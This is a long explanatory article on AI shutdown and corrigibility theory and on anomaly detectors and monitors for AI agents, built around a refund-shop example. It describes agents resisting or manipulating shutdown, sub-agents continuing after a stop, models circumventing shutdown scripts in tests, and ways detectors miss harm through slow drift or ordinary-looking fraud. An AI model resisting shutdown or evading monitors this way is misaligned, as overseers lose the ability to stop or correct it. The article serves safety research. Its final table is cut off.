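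An agent can safely leave every decision to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the agent may defer less often as the human learns more. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the agent asks the human every time when she sees only the first digit of her system's version number. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the agent send short messages can also reduce deference, but if it can communicate everything it knows, it can defer every time.

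A refund shop that gives its manager a better dashboard therefore can't be sure that an agent of this kind will consult her more. If she and the agent both play optimally, the extra information never makes them worse off. But Garber and colleagues find that it can lower the payoff if she ignores what she could infer from the agent's decision to ask. Their results still assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the human and agent have the same aims. In this model, an agent that bypasses her does so for her benefit, but an operator watching it happen would have no way of knowing that.

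### Interruptions that an agent learns from

Stopping an agent can also affect what it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that are rewarded. Suppose staff step in whenever the refund agent opens a claim above $500 and make it pass the claim to a clerk. The agent then gets little reward from large claims, so it may learn to avoid them, or to open them when staff are away.

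According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) models an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. The paper shows that off-policy methods can still learn the best policy for the original reward, as if nobody had interfered, provided the frequency of interruptions stays within certain limits.

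An off-policy method estimates what an action would be worth if the agent chose well afterwards, whatever actually happened next. Q-learning, the best-known example, does not lower its estimate for a large claim because a member of staff then took the claim away. Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, estimates an action's worth from what the agent does next, including what people force it to do, so interruptions lower its estimate.

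A safely interruptible agent hasn't learned to avoid being stopped by staff, but it has no reason to help them either, for instance by reporting a broken stop button. The result applies to learning from repeated trials, not to an agent that reads in an email that the manager plans to halt it and works out how to respond. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which rely largely on the model's own recent behaviour, so a proof about off-policy learning doesn't directly apply.

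### Corrigibility and the problem of balance

Nate Soares and three co-authors asked for more than tolerance of a stop in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad lists their four conditions for a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
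- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

The last condition matters for agents that start sub-agents. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from actual shutdown, which also requires its sub-agents to have stopped. For example, a refund agent could obey the manager's instruction while a sub-agent kept paying refunds.

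These conditions are hard to meet by adding a reward for shutting down. Suppose the refund agent expects a utility of 100 from the rest of its run, and its programmers promise it 90 for shutting down after someone presses the button. A press then lowers its expected utility by 10, so it has a reason to disable the button. If they promise 110, a press raises its expected utility by 10, so it has a reason to frighten the manager into pressing. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right number changes whenever a customer submits a new claim.

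Soares and his co-authors found a general way to adjust an agent's utility so that the two sides balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this produces, at best, an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *Absolutist AI* (2023) says that the balance is nearly impossible to achieve and that simply stipulating it is problematic. Even a perfect balance would not meet the third condition, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button gains nothing by repairing it.

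### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) showed in *The Shutdown Problem* that badly chosen rewards don't fully explain the difficulty. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely.

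Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Continuing to run is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 90. The agent's expected value is then 95 if it does nothing, 99 if it tries to prevent a press and 91 if it tries to cause one. It therefore tries to prevent a press, and would do so even if shutting down were worth 99.9, as long as trying uses up nothing it values. Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and that an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

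This would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. But Thornley also shows, in a result that Benavoli and colleagues restate, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference. A good refund agent has to distinguish finely between better and worse outcomes, so it will seldom rate continuing to run and shutting down as exactly equal.

The first theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are fairly standard rules of consistent choice, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad doesn't dispute the first five but notes that some natural replies reject the sixth. An agent could count tampering as bad in itself and leave the button alone even though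 it would rather keep running. He also compares the problem to walking his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on the ground but drops it when asked. What the dog prefers in general therefore differs from what it prefers once someone has made a request.

As a remedy, Thornley proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) an agent that doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole run of the agent. Of two runs that both end at noon, the refund agent prefers the one with more correct refunds. It has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at five, so it has nothing to gain by changing the chance of an early halt. A small improvement to either run doesn't create a preference, whereas an agent that was exactly indifferent would prefer the longer run if it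 included one more correct refund. Designers therefore don't have to balance the two runs exactly, which is where simpler schemes fail. They would still have to train an agent to have this unusual pattern of preferences and to keep it in unfamiliar situations.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make an agent perform worse. Whether this loss of performance is justified depends on how strongly real systems resist shutdown, and he thinks neither the theorems nor the tests so far have settled this.

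### Putting the stop command above every other goal

Designers who want an agent to value obeying a stop command must decide how much value to assign to it. Benavoli and colleagues argue that no finite amount is enough in general. Suppose each refund is worth 1 to the agent and obeying a stop command is worth 1,000. If the agent has more than 1,000 refunds still to issue, it does better by disobeying. At six refunds a minute, it would issue 1,000 in less than three hours. A larger bonus only increases the number of refunds needed to outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell a good refund from a bad one, because infinity plus one equals infinity plus two.

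They propose a strict ranking instead. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the manager's command, and it considers refunds only to choose between options that comply equally well, so no number of refunds can make up for disobeying. The ranking depends on the current command. If the manager has told the agent to run, switching itself off counts as disobedience.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a ranking meets their version of the shutdown conditions, assuming that preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent. They warn against leaving the agent to learn the ranking from examples. If the examples don't record whether a stop command was in force, the agent learns the behaviour preferred in most of them, which may be always running or always halting. They suggest that designers build the priority in and let the agent learn only about the task.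 They leave how to implement this to future work.

Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues observe that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" much easier because the instruction is clear, but it has a similar weakness. If the refund agent can't be sure whether a stop command has arrived, a strict ranking would require it to give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobeying even slightly. The system also needs a safe state to stop in. An autopilot, for example, needs a pilot who can take over.

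*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks an agent's goals, but uses more levels. It divides the agent's utility into five parts and gives the task by far the smallest weight. The more heavily weighted parts include deferring to commands, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth. Truthfulness removes the incentive to trick a manager into pressing the button. Nayebi proves that an agent with these weights is exactly corrigible in a single decision, in a setting like that of Garber and colleagues where the human doesn't see everything. Finite weights can be enough if designers know the most that the task could be worth, but the objection to finite bonuses would apply to a run with no fixed end.

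Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. For example, a refund agent that halts as soon as the manager tells it to can still pay fraudsters thousands of dollars before she notices.

### From model agents to trained language models

Each of these results assumes an agent with known properties, such as a fixed utility function or a particular way of learning. A language model has no utility function that anyone can read. Its developers train it on large amounts of text and then on ratings and rewards, and a goal that explains its behaviour in one situation may not explain its behaviour in another. Someone would have to show that a given model meets these assumptions before inferring from Thornley's theorems that it will resist a halt, or from the off-switch game that it will defer when it says it is unsure.

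Benavoli and colleagues use the theory to explain tests in which some language models circumvented a shutdown script to finish their task. If finishing has higher utility than obeying, an agent that maximises utility must disobey. This explanation is possible, but Thorstad offers a less dramatic one, that the experimenters had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

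Developers may also be able to train for obedience without solving the mathematical problem. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training could make corrigibility a stable trait. The paper takes this seriously as an objection to its own more pessimistic conjecture, which holds only if the trait fails to carry over to situations unlike those in training.

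Lee, Kim and Park note in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that none of the earlier formal work provides a way to measure whether a specific language-model agent is corrigible. Perez finds real progress in engineering against resistance to shutdown, but no robust solution. A refund shop would therefore do well to put its stop in the harness and at the payment provider, where it works whether or not the agent is corrigible. The agent's corrigibility matters most if it holds keys that let it change the harness or start copies of itself elsewhere, and the shop can withhold those keys.

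## How an alarm can flag trouble without explaining it

The manager of the refund shop relies on an anomaly detector to decide when to stop the agent. The detector scores the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a study of programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins, compares anomaly detection with signature detection. A signature detector looks for kinds of behaviour that its designers have listed as bad. It finds known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones. An anomaly detector treats everything unusual as suspect, so it can catch an attack that nobody has thought of, but its alarm doesn't include a description of the attack because nobody wrote one in advance.

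### From normal runs to an alarm

The shop could build a simple detector in five steps:

1. Record normal runs. The shop logs a few weeks of the agent's work, and staff check it for mistakes.
2. Turn the runs into numbers, which engineers call features. For each hour, the shop counts the refunds the agent paid and the returned parcels the warehouse scanned.
3. Fit a model of normality. Here the model consists of the average of each number, its usual spread and how closely the two numbers move together.
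4. Score each new hour by its distance from the normal pattern.
5. Set a threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

A common choice for the fourth step is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. It measures how far a case lies from the average and allows for the way the features normally vary together. Suppose the agent pays 360 refunds in an average hour and the warehouse scans 330 parcels. Both figures have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 40. They usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that they always move in step. The squared distance is then

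D² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.8²)

where a is the number of standard deviations by which refunds exceed their average, and b is the same for parcels.

| Refunds paid | Parcels scanned | a | b | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 410 | +2 | +2 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 290 | +1 | −1 | 10 |
| 320 | 370 | −1 | +1 | 10 |

The hour with 440 refunds is very busy, but its score is low because parcels have risen along with refunds. In the hour with 400 refunds, neither number is unusual by itself, but the combination is, because refunds have gone up while parcels have gone down.

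If both features follow a bell curve, a share e^(−t/2) of normal hours score above a threshold of t. A threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, or about once every four days for an agent that works around the clock. It would catch the hour with 400 refunds. A threshold of 13.8 cuts false alarms to about one every six weeks, but would miss that hour.

The manager can't tell from the score of 10 why the hour was unusual. The agent may have paid people who returned nothing, a warehouse scanner may have broken, or a manufacturer may have recalled its kettles and told customers to keep them. The score also doesn't measure harm. The hour with 320 refunds gets the same 10, although the shop paid out less than usual and the worst explanation is probably that some customers are waiting for their money. To start a diagnosis, the manager can look at the two counts and see which one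 changed. She could learn much less this way from a detector that uses thousands of numbers from inside the model.

### When unusual and harmful come apart

An anomaly detector measures how unusual something is, while the manager wants to know whether it is harmful. These are separate properties, so something can be unusual and harmful, unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary, or neither.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
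|---|---|---|
| Unusual | The agent pays hundreds of refunds for goods that nobody returned. The alarm is right. | Customers claim refunds on a recalled kettle. The alarm is false. |
| Ordinary | The agent pays a $95 claim from a fraudster with a plausible story. There is no alarm. | The agent pays a $95 claim from an honest customer. There is no alarm. |

The detector misses ordinary-looking harm because its features don't distinguish the fraudster's claim from the honest one. An email containing the wrong customer's address also looks normal to a detector that only counts emails. The shop could add features, such as whether the address in each email matches the order. But every new feature is another way for a harmless hour to look strange. The shop would have to raise its threshold to keep false alarms at the same level, and it would then miss some of the trouble it used to catch.

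Slow change can escape detection for a different reason. Refund patterns shift with the seasons, so the shop might refit its model of normal refunds every week. If the agent's wrongful refunds rise by two an hour each week, no week looks much different from the last. After a year, the agent pays 104 wrongful refunds an hour, which cost $10,400 at $100 each. Axelsson warns that an attacker may also exploit this by gradually training a self-learning detector to treat his activity as normal. The shop would catch the drift by comparing each week with a fixed reference from last year, but the reference would go out of date as the business changed.

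New work causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If the shop starts selling furniture, the average refund rises and parcels arrive days later, so the detector goes off constantly even though the agent is doing its job well. The same may happen when the shop upgrades the model that runs the agent. Until staff have recorded and checked enough new runs, the shop has no good reference for comparison, and an untested agent is also most likely to make mistakes during this period.

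### Why most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose a company runs 23 agents like the shop's. Together they make about 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. The company's detector raises an alarm on 99% of harmful calls and on 0.1% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) = about 1%

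This is surprisingly low for a detector that makes so few mistakes. It happens because only 1 in 100,000 calls is harmful, a share known as the base rate. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

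| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Catching more of the harmful calls would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 10, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found the same pattern in his example of a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting 10 records. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every break-in, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. He concluded that false alarms limit such detectors more than missed attacks do. He also doubted that the problem would ease with time, since faster computers produce more records and the number of break-ins is unlikely to grow as quickly.

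The manager's comparison of expected losses showed that a 1% chance of real trouble can justify a pause. But at $500 each, a thousand pauses a day would cost the company half a million dollars daily, and ignoring the alarms would make the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and acting on none.

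If a second detector with the same error rates also goes off, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, the chance that the trouble is real rises from 1% to about 91%. But independent detectors are hard to get. The kettle recall would set off both a detector that monitors refund amounts and one that monitors customer messages, so the two alarms together would be little more evidence than one.

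The company could also score larger units, such as an hour of one agent's work, instead of single calls. Its 23 agents work 552 agent-hours a day. If all 10 harmful calls fall within one of those hours, and the detector judges hours as accurately as it judged calls, it will raise about one real alarm a day and one false alarm every two days, so about 64% of alarms will be real. But each hour contains 1,800 calls, and 10 bad ones may hardly change the hourly totals, so the detector would probably be less accurate. Axelsson lists the choice of unit among the problems he left open.

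When the detector raises no alarm, the company can be almost certain that a given call is harmless. It could be almost certain even without the detector, because 99.999% of all calls are harmless.

### Faster alarms and more false ones

Small but lasting changes are hard to detect in any single hour. Suppose the agent starts to pay 25 extra refunds an hour to people who returned nothing, at a cost of $2,500 an hour. The gap between refunds and parcels normally averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 25, so the fault moves it by only one standard deviation. If the shop sets an hourly threshold that a normal gap exceeds once in 1,000 hours, the faulty agent will run for 55 hours on average before it sets off the alarm, and the shop will lose about $137,000.

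A cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. Each hour, it updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this hour's deviation − 0.5)

The deviation is how many standard deviations the gap is above its average. Subtracting 0.5, half the change the shop wants to detect, pulls the total back towards zero when the agent is working normally. If the deviations in the first three hours are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.8, the total goes to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.8. Once the agent develops the fault, the total rises by about 0.5 an hour on average until it reaches the threshold.

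| Alarm when the total exceeds | Average delay | Loss before the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 hours | $21,000 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 10 hours | $26,000 | 39 days |
| 8 | 16 hours | $41,000 | 2 years |

With a threshold of 5, false alarms are about as rare as with the hourly threshold, but the detector finds the fault in 10 hours instead of 55. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 adds six hours of delay and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. The right choice depends on what a false alarm costs. If each one costs the shop $2,000, a threshold of 5 is probably better as long as the fault occurs at least about once a year, because it saves $15,000 each time the fault occurs and costs less than $20,000 a year in false alarms.

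These figures are standard approximations that treat each hour as independent of the last. But a busy Saturday affects every hour of that day, so the shop should expect false alarms more often than the table shows.

A running total is slower than an hourly threshold to catch a sudden, large failure. If the agent pays 125 extra refunds an hour, the hourly threshold will usually catch it after one hour, while the running total takes about two hours to pass 8. The shop can run both detectors, and it can count refunds every five minutes instead of every hour, since neither detector can go off before a count comes in. A running total can still miss slow drift if the shop keeps refitting the average it uses to measure deviations.

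### Limits that better models cannot remove

Even a very powerful model of normal behaviour would not fix most of these errors unless its designers also said something about what trouble looks like. Several theoretical results show this for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising cases that come from a different source than the training data.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can beat random guessing against every kind of abnormal data, even if it is built with perfect knowledge of normal data. This is because a detector reduces each case to a single score, and very different kinds of behaviour can produce the same spread of scores. In the paper's example, two features follow independent bell curves, so they fall on the same side of their averages about half the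 time. Suppose that whenever they fall on opposite sides, something flips the second feature to the other side of its average, at the same distance. The behaviour is now drastically different, because the two features always fall on the same side. But each case is exactly as far from the average as before, so a detector based on that distance can't detect the change.

The theorem applies to detectors that judge one case at a time. Someone who plotted a week of cases together would see the pattern immediately. The shop could catch this particular change by scoring refunds in batches, though it would have to wait for a batch to fill.

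A second, simpler result in the same paper is that any detector will sometimes be wrong if normal and abnormal cases can look exactly alike. This applies to refunds, since an honest customer and a fraudster can send the same message about the same product.

Deep generative models learn how probable different images or other complex data are. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to small errors in the models. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely normal images and 10,000 abnormal ones that should never occur. If a model wrongly spreads just over 1% of the total probability evenly across the abnormal images, it will treat each of them as more likely than any normal one. It can still generate convincing normal images about 99% of the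 time, so its designers may not notice the error.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model were perfect. They examine detectors that flag cases where the probability density is low, meaning that few normal cases lie nearby. How many lie nearby depends on how one measures distance. Suppose 1% of the shop's refunds are between $1 and $2, and 50% are spread evenly between $100 and $200. In dollars, the lower range is twice as crowded, with 1% of refunds per dollar against 0.5% in the higher range. But on a scale where each doubling counts as the same distance, the two ranges are equally wide, and the higher one is 50 times as crowded. A detector could therefore flag a $150 refund on one scale and a $1.50 refund on the other, although both scales describe the same refunds accurately.

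Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change in how cases are described can produce almost any ranking of them from most to least normal. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the shop switches from dollars to euros, but not if it starts measuring amounts in doublings. Their proof applies to continuous quantities and assumes that every possible case has some chance of occurring in normal data. They say a similar problem arises for text, which isn't continuous, because the result depends on how a designer divides the text into pieces.

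The two papers disagree about that last assumption. Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable that nobody would draw a house number from a collection of animal photographs, in which case a perfect model would give it zero probability and catch it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images makes every picture possible in principle. The dispute matters less for the refund agent than for photographs, because fraudulent and honest claims plainly overlap.

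Designers can avoid the problem of scale by scoring each case on how likely it is in normal data relative to some background data. This ratio stays the same when the description changes. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend ratios as a principled method in their own right. But someone must choose the background data, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that this choice amounts to an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

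More data doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that no method that trains only on normal cases is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance, as the number of cases grows, for every combination of normal and abnormal data. Even when normal and abnormal cases never overlap, the guarantee can fail if there are infinitely many possible cases and the detector's rule comes from a family of limited complexity, as it usually does for neural networks of a fixed size.

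The guarantee is possible under narrower conditions. One is that the number of possible cases is finite and the detector can represent nearly every way of dividing them. Another applies when there are only finitely many kinds of normal data, and requires that a single rule work almost as well as possible on the normal data and on every kind of abnormal data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

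Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen one of these impossibility results and find ways around others. They show that a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal cases doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the detector can use any rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from case to case. But detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates the two. A $50,000 payment from a refund agent that has never paid more than $500 fits this condition well, while a $95 payment to a fraudster doesn't. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data often have helpful properties of this kind.

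These theorems mean that a low false alarm rate on normal runs, no matter how many a team tests, is no evidence that a detector will catch a new kind of harm. They don't show that a given detector will fail on a given agent.

### Asking whether the usual reason applies

An agent can issue two $95 refunds with identical tool calls, one because the parcel had arrived and the other because the customer had hidden an instruction in his message. A detector that scores only the tool calls can't tell them apart. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed looking for the difference inside the model. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

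Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake. The picture would be the same in both cases, but the model would calculate it differently. He proposes finding an explanation of how the model's calculations produce this prediction on a set of trusted examples, then testing whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm.

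This is stricter than checking whether a case looks strange. The alarm should go off when the model handles a customer's ordinary message in an unusual way, but not when it handles a bizarre message in the usual way. No person has to state or even understand the usual reason, as long as software can find and test the explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the aim as extracting a signal that something is anomalous "instead of attempting to understand all facets of a model's internal reasoning". The manager would know that the agent's reason for paying the refund was unusual, but not what the reason was.

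Christiano hopes the method could catch a model that behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal and acts differently once people rely on it. People could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. He adds that this may not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

#### What the trusted data must be like

Bad reasons can appear in the trusted examples, but only rarely, and someone must set an upper limit on how often. Christiano calls this limit ε. In the simplest version of his method, the software considers every set of reasons that together explain at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trusted examples. If any of those sets fails to explain a new case, the software treats the case as suspect.

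Suppose the shop's trusted refunds happened for four reasons: a warehouse scan (90%), a courier's photograph of the parcel (9%), a goodwill gesture by the manager (0.6%) and a hidden instruction (0.4%). Nobody at the shop knows about the hidden instructions.

| Limit on bad reasons (ε) | New refund due to a hidden instruction | New refund due to goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Passes | Passes |
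| 0.5% | Alarm | Passes |
| 1% | Alarm | Alarm |

With a limit of 0.5%, the software can leave out hidden instructions as a reason, because the other reasons still explain 99.6% of the trusted refunds. It therefore flags new refunds that depend on hidden instructions. It can't leave out goodwill, because the remaining reasons explain only 99.4%. If the shop underestimates the problem and sets the limit at 0.3%, refunds that depend on hidden instructions pass as normal. If it cautiously chooses 1%, it also gets alarms about harmless goodwill refunds. None of the three limits would catch an agent that had wrongly paid one claim in twenty since its first day, and neither would an ordinary detector.

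The method therefore doesn't require anyone to follow the agent's reasons as it runs, but somebody must first check the reference data well enough to know that bad reasons are rare in it. This is difficult when the harm looks ordinary, because staff who check refunds one by one may miss the same hidden instructions that the detector is supposed to find.

The reasons must also be separable, like the terms in a sum. If the software could separate them arbitrarily, it could always construct a reason that looked legitimate and covered the bad case.

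#### Good actions for new reasons

An agent sometimes ought to act for a reason that never came up in the trusted examples. If nobody tried to rob the vault in those examples, a clever new defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. Christiano considers this a more severe problem than the false alarms about rare reasons. Vaniver, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, thought that in the typical important case, we want an AI system to act for unusual reasons.

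Christiano suggests using two measurements that share a cause. A safe diamond appears on camera and presses on a weight sensor beneath it. A successful defence affects both measurements by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to fake each one separately. The software could accept new reasons for the readings if they work through the shared cause, and flag those that don't. Likewise, the shop could record a returned parcel's scan and weight, since both normally depend on a real parcel having arrived.

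The proposal is incomplete. Christiano wrote that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour might be impossible. Researchers can still test the general idea on simpler cases. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable shortcut when it began with "Bob:". The shortcut is sometimes right, so a detector has to tell the two methods apart even when their answers match. According to the group's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of its new mechanistic methods consistently did better than simpler ones that use only activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs.

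## Tests of detectors on agent runs and model internals

The theorems about anomaly detection apply to detectors that learn only from normal behaviour. Most of the detectors that researchers have tried on agents resemble signature detectors instead, because their designers gave them a list of forbidden acts or trained them on examples of failure. Of the detectors below, only those that monitor the model's internals learn from normal behaviour alone.

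### Alarms that come in time

A detector can recognise a bad run and still raise the alarm too late to help. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether and when detectors raise the alarm. Language models wrote the test runs, in which agents write and execute code, based on 127 patterns of misconduct that the researchers had collected from agents they monitored, security databases and reports of AI failures. The agent does its task faithfully in a clean run, but in a rogue run it departs from the task at a known step, for example by copying passwords to an outside address.

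The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, based on patterns not used to develop the detectors. Each detector read a run one step at a time, before each step took effect, and only its first alarm counted. The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which that alarm came at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. If an agent turns rogue at step 8, an alarm at any step from 8 to 11 is early. An alarm at step 12 is late, and one at step 5 does not count because the agent has not yet turned rogue.

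| Detector | How it works | Rogue runs detected | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | GPT-4.1-mini rates each step in context | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Hybrid | Pattern guard first, judge for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |
| Pattern guard | 847 search patterns for suspicious code | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| Constraint guard | 23 kinds of rule, such as no calls to unapproved addresses | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |

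Picking a step at random would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, so the pattern guard's timing was no better than chance. On average, its first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Halting the run at that point would still prevent the harm, but only because the guard would halt most runs, good or bad. The judge raised an early alarm on 92 of the 108 rogue runs, and the pattern guard on about 21.

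One set of 847 patterns is not enough to establish Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. The guard that uses these patterns had a false alarm rate of only 18.6% on a larger set of 1,278 runs, although its designers had developed the patterns on similar material. Rules also work well where the forbidden act is easy to define, such as a refund above $500.

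The judge's good timing helps only if the shop responds to the alarm quickly. Three steps take the refund agent six seconds, which hardly matters if the manager then takes five minutes to decide. To benefit from an early alarm, the shop would need an automatic pause or an approval gate for suspicious steps.

On the larger set, the judge's early intervention rate also fell with run length, from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. No run was longer than 20 steps, and the refund agent completes 20 steps in 40 seconds.

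### How many of the alarms would be real

Half the runs in the main test were rogue, far more than any operator should expect, so Felicia and colleagues recalculated the results for a base rate of 8.1%. At that rate, 60% of the judge's alarms would be real, compared with 8.9% of the pattern guard's. An alarm from the pattern guard would be almost useless to an operator, since a flagged run would be barely more likely to be rogue than a run picked at random.

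The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a generated test set (639 of 7,935), not a measured rate of how often agents go wrong. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates from 24% to 82%. But those benchmarks give agents risky or harmful tasks to see how they respond, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues also explain that real rogue events were too rare in production logs for statistical evaluation, which is a reason to expect a figure lower than 8.1%.

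The table also includes a judge that runs on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This judge detected 88% of rogue runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

| Share of runs that are rogue | Real alarms, GPT-4.1-mini judge | Real alarms, o4-mini judge | Real alarms, pattern guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 0.1% |

Suppose the refund shop handles 8,640 claims a day, each claim is one run, and one run in 1,000 goes wrong. At the GPT-4.1-mini judge's error rates, the shop would get about 8 real alarms a day and more than 480 false ones.

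The false alarm rates are uncertain. The judge's 5.6% comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12%. Across that interval, between 42% and 76% of its alarms could be real at the 8.1% base rate. The o4-mini judge's 0.9% comes from a single false alarm.

On the larger set, the GPT-4.1-mini judge detected 62% of rogue runs and raised false alarms on 36.4% of clean ones. At those rates, only 13% of its alarms would be real. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set more trustworthy because the larger one shares its templates with the development data. The shared templates explain why the pattern guard did better on the larger set, but it is less clear why the judge did much worse. An operator would benefit from measuring the false alarm rate on her own agent's runs before relying on either figure.

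### Finding the step that went wrong

An operator who wants to roll an agent back needs to know where the trouble started. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a detector to find that step. They needed many faulty runs with the fault marked, so they manufactured them from good runs in three stages:

1. They took successful runs from an existing collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical surroundings. A model filtered out runs with unsound reasoning.
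2. They changed one step, usually near the middle. Some changes put in a bad inference or a wrong tool call. Others added a pointless loop, or made the task impossible or already finished so that the agent should have stopped.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run as though the agent had carried on from the altered step.

In a refund run, for example, Liu and colleagues might swap the order number in the second call and have a model write the three calls that follow. The method produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. When people checked 500 samples, they agreed with the recorded location of the fault in 94.5% of cases.

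Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on most of these runs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with four general models without this training. The F1 score in the table combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, and the best possible score is 100. A model got credit for location only if it named the exact step and produced text that roughly matched the recorded error.

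| Detector | F1 for finding a fault | Score for locating it |
|---|---|---|
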